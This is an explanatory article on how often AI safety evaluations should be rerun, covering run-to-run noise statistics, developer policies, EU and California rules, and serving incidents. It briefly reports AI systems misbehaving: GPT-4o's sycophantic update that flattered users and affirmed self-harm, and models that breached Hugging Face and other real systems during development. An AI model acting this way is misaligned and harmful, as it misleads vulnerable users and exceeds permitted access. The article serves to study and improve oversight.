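# How often to rerun safety evaluations when model behaviour varies from run to run

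## What is being repeated, and why the score changes

A safety evaluation is a test that estimates how an AI system might cause harm, and how often. Companies that build large language models, the technology behind chatbots and AI agents, run these tests before releasing a model and often again afterwards. Government institutes and outside researchers run their own. The result is usually a number, such as the percentage of harmful requests a chatbot agreed to help with. Repeating an evaluation on an unchanged model often gives a slightly different number. If a system scores higher in June than it did in March, the tester therefore has to decide whether the system has become more dangerous or the difference is due to chance.

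### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation starts from a set of prompts (written requests) or, for an agent that works with tools, a set of tasks. The model responds to each one, and a judge, either a person or another language model, marks each response as safe or unsafe. The evaluator turns the marks into a score, such as a violation rate, which is the share of responses that break the rule under test. One pass through the full set is a run. The sets tend to be small. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that the common ones hold 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some researchers cut them to 50 or fewer, often to reduce computation.

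A safety evaluation usually tests more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat interface. If a developer replaces the content filter, the score can change even though the model is the same. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) asks that evaluation reports record the system version, environment, tasks, success criteria and elicitation (the prompting, tools and tuning that testers use to get a model's best performance). Without this record, readers cannot tell whether a later evaluation tested the same thing.

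Safety evaluations also have different aims. A propensity test measures what a system tends to do, such as whether an agent admits failing at a task. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) separates such tests from capability tests, which measure what a system can do, whether or not it tends to do it. A dangerous capability test is a capability test for an ability that could itself unlock severe harm. According to a Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), it is meant to find out whether a system is approaching or has passed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Testers may use a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the safeguards that make it refuse. A safeguard test instead leaves the refusals and filters in place and counts how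 often a harmful request gets past them.

A propensity or safeguard score is normally an average, and luck can push it up or down. A low score on a dangerous-capability test, however, may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers elicited it badly. In the second case, more runs with the same elicitation will keep producing the same low score.

### Repeating and rerunning

Running an evaluation again can mean repeating it straight away or rerunning it later. Suppose a chatbot has a violation rate of 5% in March. The evaluator might run the same test four more times that afternoon and average the five results. These repeats make the March estimate more precise. The evaluator might also rerun the test in June to see whether anything has changed. That comparison is affected by noise in both the March and June figures. If the evaluator ran the test only once in March, fifty repeats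 on the June version cannot reduce the noise in the March figure. The evaluator would need to run the March version again, if it is still available.

Periodic evaluation happens in separate rounds, each prompted by a date or an event such as a new model. Continuous evaluation keeps sampling the deployed system and updates the results as data arrive, for instance by judging a random share of live responses or sending a few test prompts every hour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that evaluations of dangerous capability "can't be run constantly in practice". That is understandable, since some of them are trials in which people attempt a difficult task with an AI system's help. An automatic test of refusals costs far less to run continuously.

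The evaluator needs to know how much the score varies when neither the system nor the test has changed. This variation is run-to-run noise.

### Where the variation comes from

Token sampling is the most familiar source of run-to-run variation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, then draws one at random according to those probabilities, so it may refuse a request nine times and answer it on the tenth.

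A setting called temperature controls how readily the model picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one, but the serving hardware can still make the output vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition matters. For example, adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives 0, while cancelling the huge numbers first gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The same prompt can therefore get different responses at quiet and busy hours, because a tiny numerical difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. Potatmitis, Ramani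 and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, found that scores on reasoning tests still varied from run to run at temperature zero.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation between runs, because this changes the behaviour being tested. For example, a model might respond to a prompt that calls for a one-word answer with the unsafe word 30% of the time at its normal temperature. At temperature zero it would give the safe word every time, so the test would miss a failure that nearly one in three users would see.

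The remaining sources of variation are choices that someone made before the run began. Prompt wording matters because a model may refuse a blunt request but grant a polite version of it. The choice of prompts matters too, since another evaluator testing the same rule would have written a different set, perhaps a harder one. Judges differ over borderline cases, such as a refusal that goes on to give half the answer. The training seed fixes the random choices made during training, so two models built by the same recipe with different seeds differ somewhat.

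Repeating an evaluation averages out the randomness of token sampling, and the effects of batching too, provided the repeats do not all run during the same period of low traffic. A language model used as a judge also samples tokens at random. Repeats average out the resulting inconsistency in its scores, but they do not correct a judge that is too lenient. They also do not average out the effects of prompt wording, prompt selection or training seed, because these stay the same in every repeat.

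Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, puts this into a formula. Leaving out the terms for interactions, the variance of the average score is roughly

prompts/N + wordings/V + judges/M + repeats/(N × V × M × R)

where each word stands for the variance from that source, and the evaluator uses N prompts, V wordings, M judges and R repeats. R appears only in the last term. With one wording and one judge, the two middle terms keep their full size however large R grows. When Messing took a fixed set of responses from a safety benchmark and had three AI models judge them, differences between the judges made up the largest share of the variance, and asking the same judge again contributed almost nothing.

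The training seed can affect a comparison between a model and its successor, but not a comparison between reruns on the same deployed model. If the successor scores worse, it may really be worse, and users will then see the worse behaviour, but the cause could be an unlucky seed rather than the new training method. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a training seed can shift the answers to many questions together. The formulas below assume that chance acts on each prompt separately, so they do not describe the seed's effect.

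### The standard error and its two parts

The usual measure of uncertainty in a score is its standard error, the typical distance between the score and the value that it estimates. If each of n responses is either safe or unsafe and a share p of them is unsafe, Miller gives the standard error as

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score make a 95% confidence interval. For a violation rate of 5% on 400 prompts, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/400), or 1.09 percentage points.

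The formula treats the prompts as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones, and its answer mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Give each prompt its own probability x of producing an unsafe response. Prompts differ in x, which creates between-prompt variance. And a prompt whose x lies strictly between 0 and 1 will sometimes fail and sometimes not, which creates within-prompt variance, equal to x(1 − x) for that prompt. The two add up:

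variance of the score = (between-prompt variance + average within-prompt variance)/n

Wang scales the between-prompt and within-prompt parts of the variance by the number of prompts and calls their square roots data noise and prediction noise, respectively. Using K responses per prompt divides the within-prompt part by K but leaves the between-prompt part unchanged.

In an invented example, 360 of 400 prompts never produce an unsafe response and the other 40 do so half the time. A run yields 20 violations on average, a rate of 5%. The average within-prompt variance is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, because a tenth of the prompts have a variance of 0.25 and the rest have none. The between-prompt variance is 0.1 × 0.5² − 0.05² = 0.0225. The two sum to 0.0475, which matches the simple formula, 0.05 × 0.95.

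The run-to-run noise on these 400 prompts comes only from the within-prompt variance, and its standard deviation is √(0.025/400), or 0.79 percentage points. Treating each run as 40 coin tosses gives the same result: an average of 20 violations with a standard deviation of about 3.2, which is 0.79% of 400. About nineteen runs in twenty will score between 3.5% and 6.5% even if the model hasn't changed. Averaging over more repeats can make this noise as small as needed, but it does much less to improve the estimate of how the model would behave on new prompts of the same kind.

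| Responses per prompt | Standard error for the same 400 prompts | Standard error for new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 points | 1.09 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.75 |

The last 0.75 points come from having only 400 prompts, and the cure is more prompts.

An evaluator cannot work out the split from the overall score. If 20 prompts always failed and 380 never did, the violation rate would again be 5% and the simple formula would give 1.09 points, but every run would score the same. If all 400 prompts failed one time in twenty, the run-to-run noise would be the full 1.09 points and repeats could remove all of it. The evaluator therefore needs at least two responses per prompt to find out which case applies. Wang recommends measuring the variance for each prompt and then averaging, because the spread of a few whole-run scores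 is a very unreliable estimate of the noise.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows limits to Miller's formulas that matter particularly for safety scores. The ordinary interval is too narrow for sets of fewer than a few hundred items, and it has zero width when a model has no violations. For a run of 100 prompts with no violations, the Wilson interval, one of the recommended replacements, allows for a true violation rate of up to about 3.7%.

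*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST warns that the usual error bar is too wide for the fixed set. In the example, it would be 1.09 points instead of the correct 0.79.

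The usual error bar can also be too narrow for new prompts if the test contains groups of related prompts. Miller found standard errors up to three times too small on tests where several questions share one passage of text. Suppose the 400 prompts were 40 scenarios in ten variants each, and the 40 troublesome prompts all belonged to four scenarios. The standard error for new scenarios would be 2.5 points, while the run-to-run noise would still be 0.79 points.

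### What a fixed set of prompts is good for

Keeping the prompts fixed is the better design for detecting change, because each prompt is compared with itself. When the same 400 prompts are rerun on an unchanged model, the differences between prompts cancel, and the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.79 × √2, or 1.12 points. With fresh prompts each time, it would be 1.54 points. Repeating the runs in both rounds can push this noise towards zero on the fixed set, but even unlimited repeats could not bring it below 1.06 points with fresh prompts. If the model has changed, the differences between prompts cancel only partly, but fixed prompts still help as long as the model mostly has trouble with the same prompts as before.

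The score is a weaker guide to the risk in real use. The standard error for new prompts covers only prompts of the same kind as those in the set, and the set is not a random sample of what users type. Beyer and colleagues describe the common sets as mostly short, single requests in English with a repetitive structure. Real conversations are longer and change subject, and a model can fail in ways that no prompt in the set provokes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed GPT-4o's strong tendency to flatter users, which led the model to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some of them, including self-harm.

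## The case for periodic evaluation, by date or by trigger

The argument for testing in separate rounds starts with the fact that developers normally leave a model's weights alone after release. The weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how the model responds. If the developer also leaves the surrounding instructions and filters alone, each prompt is as likely to produce an unsafe response in June as it was in March. A June test then samples the same distribution again, which can make the March estimate more precise but cannot reveal a change. The time to test again is when somebody alters the system, and the developer knows when that happens.

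Companies sometimes change deployed systems without announcing it, so outsiders may not know that a system has changed. A model whose weights stay fixed can also become more dangerous as people learn to get more out of it. Better prompts or tools may let it finish a task that it failed six months earlier. For this reason, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on models that could cause severe harm, regards "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model as a lower bound". (A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time.) This is a reason to repeat dangerous-capability tests every few months, though hardly every hour.

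Good elicitation also takes time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required testers to use helpful-only versions of a model and to consider the software tools, extra training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker might use. Anthropic ideally wanted to finish the tests and make the resulting decision "within about a month". OpenAI's most demanding tests can include experiments in a biology laboratory. A team that had to repeat such work every week would have to leave most of it out. The result would be worse than a noisy score, because repeats cannot correct poor elicitation and a narrow error bar would make the model look reliably safe.

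Separate rounds make comparison easier, because within one round a team can hold the prompts, the judge and the elicitation fixed and run the old and new models side by side. A round also gives outsiders a finished body of evidence to examine. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a full external review starts when Anthropic sends reviewers a private version of its risk report. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with the report's main claims or redactions. This would be hard if the results changed every day. So far, though, Anthropic describes such reviews as an experiment, and the policy requires them in only two cases. The first is when a report both covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that the public cannot judge its conclusions. The second is when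 the trust that helps oversee the company requests a review.

The last advantage of periodic evaluation is that it produces fewer false alarms. Suppose a test for change gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the model has not changed. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, with two independent checks, and 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%, with weekly ones. An evaluator who checks every week needs different statistical methods to prevent this, while one who checks twice a year can manage with the ordinary ones.

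### By date: how Anthropic's interval grew

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" or after three months. A fourfold rise means that the new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training computation.

Anthropic missed the three-month deadline within the first year. In its October 2024 review, it reported finishing its latest evaluations three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It said the delay had let its teams refine their elicitation and produce better evaluations. It then extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". According to the policy's change log, the three-month schedule had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing".

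This is direct evidence that frequent testing can make tests worse, but it comes from one company explaining its own missed deadline, and Anthropic gave no scores from before and after the extra days. A more informative admission in the same review is that some of the evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N (the model tries several times and the tester keeps the best answer) and chain-of-thought prompting (the tester asks the model to reason in steps). Both are standard and fairly easy to apply. If a capable team left them out, testing more often would probably not have helped.

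By 2025 the policy had two stages, the first of which was a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo comprehensive testing. A model met that standard if its effective compute had risen fourfold, as judged by automated tests in the risky domains, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic measured the second condition "in calendar time, since we do not yet have a metric" for those improvements. The date was therefore a substitute for measuring how much more people had learned to get out of the same weights, which nobody could do. This is a good reason to include a date in the rules, even for a model that has not changed.

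A periodic result also has to stay valid until the next round. Under the 2025 policy, testers were therefore asked to forecast, informally, whether further training and better elicitation would raise the scores before then. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could order a full assessment early.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Its recurring commitment is now to publish a Risk Report "every 3-6 months", which describes the dangers of its models and its safeguards against them. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. It covers every public model, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, if the risks come from automated research or from high-stakes misalignment (a model with wide access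 and influence working against its developer's intentions). The report automatically covers any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of a single model in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has publicly analysed. It has 30 days from that determination to publish, but the model may already have been in use for some time. If the company took two months to decide, the public might not learn of the risk until three months after the model went into use.

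Version 3.4 requires each report to give evaluation results for every model it covers but sets no maximum age for them, so a new report can contain old results. For example, a developer might test a model in January and include the results in a report on 1 July. The next report could come as late as 1 January, so a reader in late December might be relying on tests that are eleven months old. The developer may well have retested the model by then, but the reporting schedule doesn't require it to.

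Anthropic says it wants its slower reports to be more thorough than the system cards that accompany each release, "staying applicable over several months". It introduced the 30-day gap so that authors would not have to incorporate very recent changes at short notice. This extends the 2024 reasoning about testing to report writing.

### By trigger: OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's policy has no fixed interval. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks the company's existing safeguards report does not address. The examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any agent that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only employees use it. A significant change to an existing model's deployment, such as letting customers fine-tune it, also counts, as does a minor update that proves unexpectedly capable.

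Testing then has two tiers. OpenAI runs the Scalable Evaluations, a set of automated tests, on every covered model. These tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a Deep Dive, which may involve outside experts or laboratory studies. A high score does not start a Deep Dive automatically, and the committee can request one without a high score. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company needed automated tests that could keep pace with more frequent releases of improved models, and expert-led work to check that those tests were "measuring the right things".

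A case from August 2026 shows the strength of this arrangement. A few days of evaluations of Astra, an unreleased model, together with expert assessments, led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability, the higher of its two thresholds (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that the model did meet the threshold. Confirmation had taken more than three weeks. A test run every six months would have caught the jump as early as the first warning only by luck.

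Google uses a similar sequence with more steps. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) requires a critical capability assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. The assessment centres on "early warning evaluations", which test how close the model is to a Critical Capability Level, Google's term for a capability threshold. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe.

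For later versions of the same model, Google first checks whether a full assessment is necessary. After a round of post-training, which adapts a model once its main training is complete, staff compare the new version with the last one they fully assessed. They look at general benchmarks and features such as the model's size and origin, and may run a light form of the early warning evaluations. Google does a new full assessment only if the version is materially more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable.

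A model may cross a dangerous capability level between evaluations, whether a date or a trigger starts them. To address this, Google sets an alert threshold somewhat below the Critical Capability Level. The threshold is meant to signal that the level "may be reached before a critical capability assessment is conducted again". When a model reaches the threshold, Google assesses how close the danger is and draws up a response plan.

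The right distance between the alert level and the dangerous level depends on how fast models improve and how often the developer tests them. Suppose the dangerous level corresponds to a score of 60% on some test and scores have been rising by 4 points a month. With six months between rounds, a model could gain 24 points, so the alert has to catch any model with a true score of 36% or more. With three months between rounds, that figure is 48%. The alert must be set lower still to allow for noise. If the standard error is 2 points, the developer must lower it by 3.3 points, to about 33% for the six-month schedule, to have a 95% chance of catching a model whose true score is 36%. The developer can therefore test less often if it sets the alert lower, but some of the models that trigger the alert will still be far from the dangerous level.

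Anthropic tried to quantify this margin and gave up. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, so that tests would give warning while a model was still well short of the threshold. Because assessments were due at every fourfold increase, a model that passed one could not, in theory, reach the threshold before the next. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and said that its techniques could not confidently make the predictions the buffer required. It relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. Google leaves the size of its margin to judgement. It says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress is so fast that the buffer is no longer adequate. It may also move the alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the model is found to be still far from the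 Critical Capability Level.

### What Europe and California require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, combines dates with triggers. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that they define themselves. A trigger point may be a stage of development, an amount of training computation, a wider group of users or the passage of time. If these tests, or reports from real use, suggest a problem, the developer looks more closely or carries out a full risk assessment.

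The developer must also carry out a full assessment before it puts a model on the market, and again whenever it has to update its Model Report, the document in which it justifies the model's risks to the EU's AI Office. It has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident, has materially undermined this justification. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before it releases the changed model.

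The Code also requires a developer to update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months. The developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The first exception reflects the argument from frozen weights. It does not fully answer the objection about elicitation, because a developer that has not tried new elicitation methods on an old model may sincerely believe that its capabilities are the same.

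California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. The recurring duty closest to evaluation is to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer has notified to the office. The law does not set a schedule for the assessments themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both handle the statute's requirements in separate compliance documents, which in OpenAI's case is its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026).

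### Dates against triggers

The European rule requires an update every six months, but exempts developers whose model is unchanged or who are about to replace their best model. The duty therefore falls mainly on models that have changed, where a new assessment is worthwhile. This weakens the objection that fixed dates ignore risk. Critics object that a developer must write the same report about a model that has barely changed as about one that has gained a dangerous skill, and that the staff who write it could be testing next month's release.

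Triggers direct effort to where the risk has changed, but someone has to decide whether a trigger has occurred, and in the company policies that is the developer. OpenAI judges whether there is a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, Google whether an increase in ability is "material", and Anthropic whether a new model is "significantly more capable". Each of these judgements can be wrong in good faith, and a company that is eager to release has a reason to decide that the trigger has not occurred. A date needs no such judgement, which is why Anthropic could report that it had missed its deadline by three days.

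A series of small updates can also add up to a large change without triggering an assessment. Suppose each update to a model is equivalent to a 1.5-fold increase in effective compute, and the rule requires a full assessment at a fourfold increase. A developer that compares each update only with the one before never has to run an assessment. But if it uses the last fully assessed version as the baseline, it has to run one at the fourth update, when the total increase reaches 1.5⁴, or about 5.1. Anthropic's 2025 policy and Google's framework both use this baseline. OpenAI asks whether a change makes its existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable", which could lead to the same result but leaves more to judgement.

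Noise is a further weakness when a cheap test decides whether an expensive one takes place. If a model's true success rate is 52% on an automated test of 100 tasks with an indicative threshold of 50%, the standard error is about 5 points, and a single run will score below 50% about three times in ten. A developer that relied on the score alone would then skip the expensive test. Repeating the cheap test, lowering the threshold, or having a committee consider more than the score would reduce this risk. OpenAI's process is supposed to work in the last of these ways. Scheduled evaluations also help, because a model missed in March would be tested again in, say, September.

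The written rules do not guarantee that second chance. The table shows how each one applies to a public model that its developer has not changed.

| Rule | What starts a new assessment or report | Fixed interval for retesting an unchanged public model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold effective compute, or three months | Three months |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of better elicitation | Six months, plus about a month for testing |
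| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A significantly more capable model; a report every 3–6 months | None |
| OpenAI, version 2 | A deployment that might reach a new threshold | None |
| Google, version 3.1 | A new model, or a material gain in ability | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Release, material change, or the developer's own trigger points; six-monthly updates with exceptions | None, unless the developer chooses one |
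| SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified model | None |

Google comes closest to an exception. Once a model is good enough at hiding its actions and understanding its own situation to reach a particular Tracked Capability Level, the company promises "periodic residual risk assessments" of misalignment, without saying how often.

Duties that depend on a release also put pressure on the testers. By the time the final version of a model is ready, the company may have announced a date and promised access to customers, and every extra day of elicitation delays the product. Anthropic's Risk Reports avoid this because they do not accompany releases. But a date can also cause a rush, as the three-month interval did. The pressure seems to depend on how much slack the rule leaves. The current range of three to six months lets Anthropic postpone a report by weeks without breaking its policy,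 whereas a fixed deadline would force it to choose between a late report and a poor one.

A release trigger also doesn't cover models that stay inside the company, and by 2026 such models had already caused incidents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. A test just before release would have come too late if the harm occurred during development. OpenAI's policy allows for testing at a checkpoint during training if the company's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, but this safeguard depends on the forecasts being accurate.

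OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The company promised to revise that framework but gave no date, and two weeks later it still judged Astra by the existing thresholds. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice. Under such a rule, a large training run would itself trigger a safety review, whether or not the company ever released the model.

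## The case for continuous evaluation

Every trigger in these policies depends on somebody knowing that the system has changed. Supporters of continuous evaluation argue that often nobody knows, because the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before each conversation), the filters, the tools or the software that distributes requests among the chips can change without a new model, and sometimes without the company's consent. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt three times in 2025. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the other.

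Harm can also go unseen between rounds of testing. If a system changes on a random day and its developer tests it every six months, the average wait until the next test is three months. If a chatbot answers a million requests a day and its violation rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, it commits 1,000 extra violations a day, or about 91,000 over three months. A continuous check with a detection delay (the time between the change and the alarm) of five days would limit the number to about 5,000, if staff fixed the fault at once.

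Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, sets out how such a check would work. The operator records each interaction as a prompt, a response and any feedback, and gives it a score Z, for example 1 if the response broke a rule and 0 if it did not. A monitor combines all the scores so far into one statistic, W, and raises an alarm at the first interaction t for which

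W(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b

The operator sets the limit b based on the system's behaviour during a reference period. A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays detection.

Xie wants operators to ask "Has the system's behavior changed?" as well as whether a given answer is good. If an alarm signals a change, they might recalibrate the system, call in human reviewers or suspend a feature. Any guarantee based on the earlier data would lapse until they re-established it. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. It notes that successive interactions depend on one another, because users adapt to earlier replies and tools feed their results back into the conversation. Formulas that treat prompts as independent can therefore give the wrong error bars for live traffic.

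Live traffic also changes when users behave differently. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and the system complies with a fifth of them, so the violation rate over all traffic is 0.2%. If a popular video about jailbreaks doubles the share of harmful requests, the rate rises to 0.4%, even though the system treats each request as before. Xie includes this kind of shift among the things a monitor should detect, which is reasonable because the system is giving twice as many harmful answers. But the increase doesn't give the developer a reason to withdraw last week's update. Sending a fixed set of test prompts every hour would show whether the system had changed, but would find only the failures that somebody had thought to test for.

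### Faults that came and went

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, without changing its name. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

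OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The change had prompted testing, as it should have, but the tests were too narrow. Running them every hour from 25 April would have produced the same good results. Watching real use exposed the problem within about three days, because users brought situations that nobody had written a test for.

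Three faults in Anthropic's serving software, none involving a new model, made Claude's answers worse between early August and early September 2025. A routing error sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August and, after a change in how Anthropic balanced its traffic, 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. InfoQ (2025) describes the other two faults. A misconfigured group of servers corrupted the output of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and that of Sonnet 4 until 2 September. A bug in the compiler, which translates the model's calculations into instructions for the chips, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

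Users noticed the drop in Claude's quality before Anthropic did. Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* (2025). Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the decline users were reporting and that its own privacy controls slowed the investigation. On 17 September, Anthropic declared the incident over in its status report *Model output quality* (2025).

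The routing error would have been hard to find even with frequent tests, because most requests went to the right place. Suppose, for illustration, that misrouted requests had a violation rate of 15% instead of 5%. The overall rate would have risen by 0.08 percentage points in early August, about a tenth of the run-to-run noise in the earlier example of 400 prompts, and by 1.6 points at the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted. The complaints were about the quality of Claude's answers, not their safety, but a fault that changes which tokens a model picks could plausibly affect refusals too.

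A similar incident followed in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, 2026) traces several weeks of complaints to three changes in the product around the model. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent respond faster. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more.

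Anthropic began investigating users' reports in early March but had trouble telling them from normal variation in feedback. At first, neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. The bug had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to notice. Weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of harm from the length instruction. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set, removing lines of the system prompt one at a time.

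Tests every six months would probably have missed most of these faults, but weekly tests would have run during most of them. The table gives the chance that a one-day test would have run during each fault, assuming the fault was equally likely to start on any day.

| Fault | Approximate duration | Test every six months | Test every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 5 days | 3% | 71% |
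| Sonnet 4 routing error | 30 days | 16% | 100% |
| Sonnet 4 corrupted output | 8 days | 4% | 100% |
| Haiku 3.5 compiler bug | 13 days | 7% | 100% |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | 34 days | 19% | 100% |
| Claude Code, discarded reasoning | 15 days | 8% | 100% |
| Claude Code, length instruction | 4 days | 2% | 57% |

Running tests more often helps only if they can detect the fault, and the evidence on this point is less favourable to continuous evaluation. OpenAI's tests did not cover the behaviour, and Anthropic's missed the decline in 2025 and at first did not reproduce the one in 2026. None of these incidents shows that the developer would have caught the fault sooner by running its existing tests more often. Anthropic's remedies in 2026 were largely periodic: a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and slower rollouts for changes that might make the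 agent less capable.

### Checking that an API still serves the same model

Researchers who check models from outside provide better evidence. Many companies offer models through an API, which lets other programs send prompts and receive responses. A model served at a particular provider's address is called an endpoint. The provider can change what it serves there without telling customers, for instance by storing the model's weights with fewer digits to save money (quantization).

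Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a comparison of two samples. They collected responses from an endpoint and from a reference copy of the model, compared them by character or token, and measured whether texts from different sources differed more than texts from the same source. In simulations with about ten responses to each of 25 prompts, the test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 (35%) differed from the weights Meta had released. At the 5% false-positive rate used in the simulations, the test would flag one or two endpoints by chance. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They ran only one round, so the results don't show whether any endpoint changed over time.

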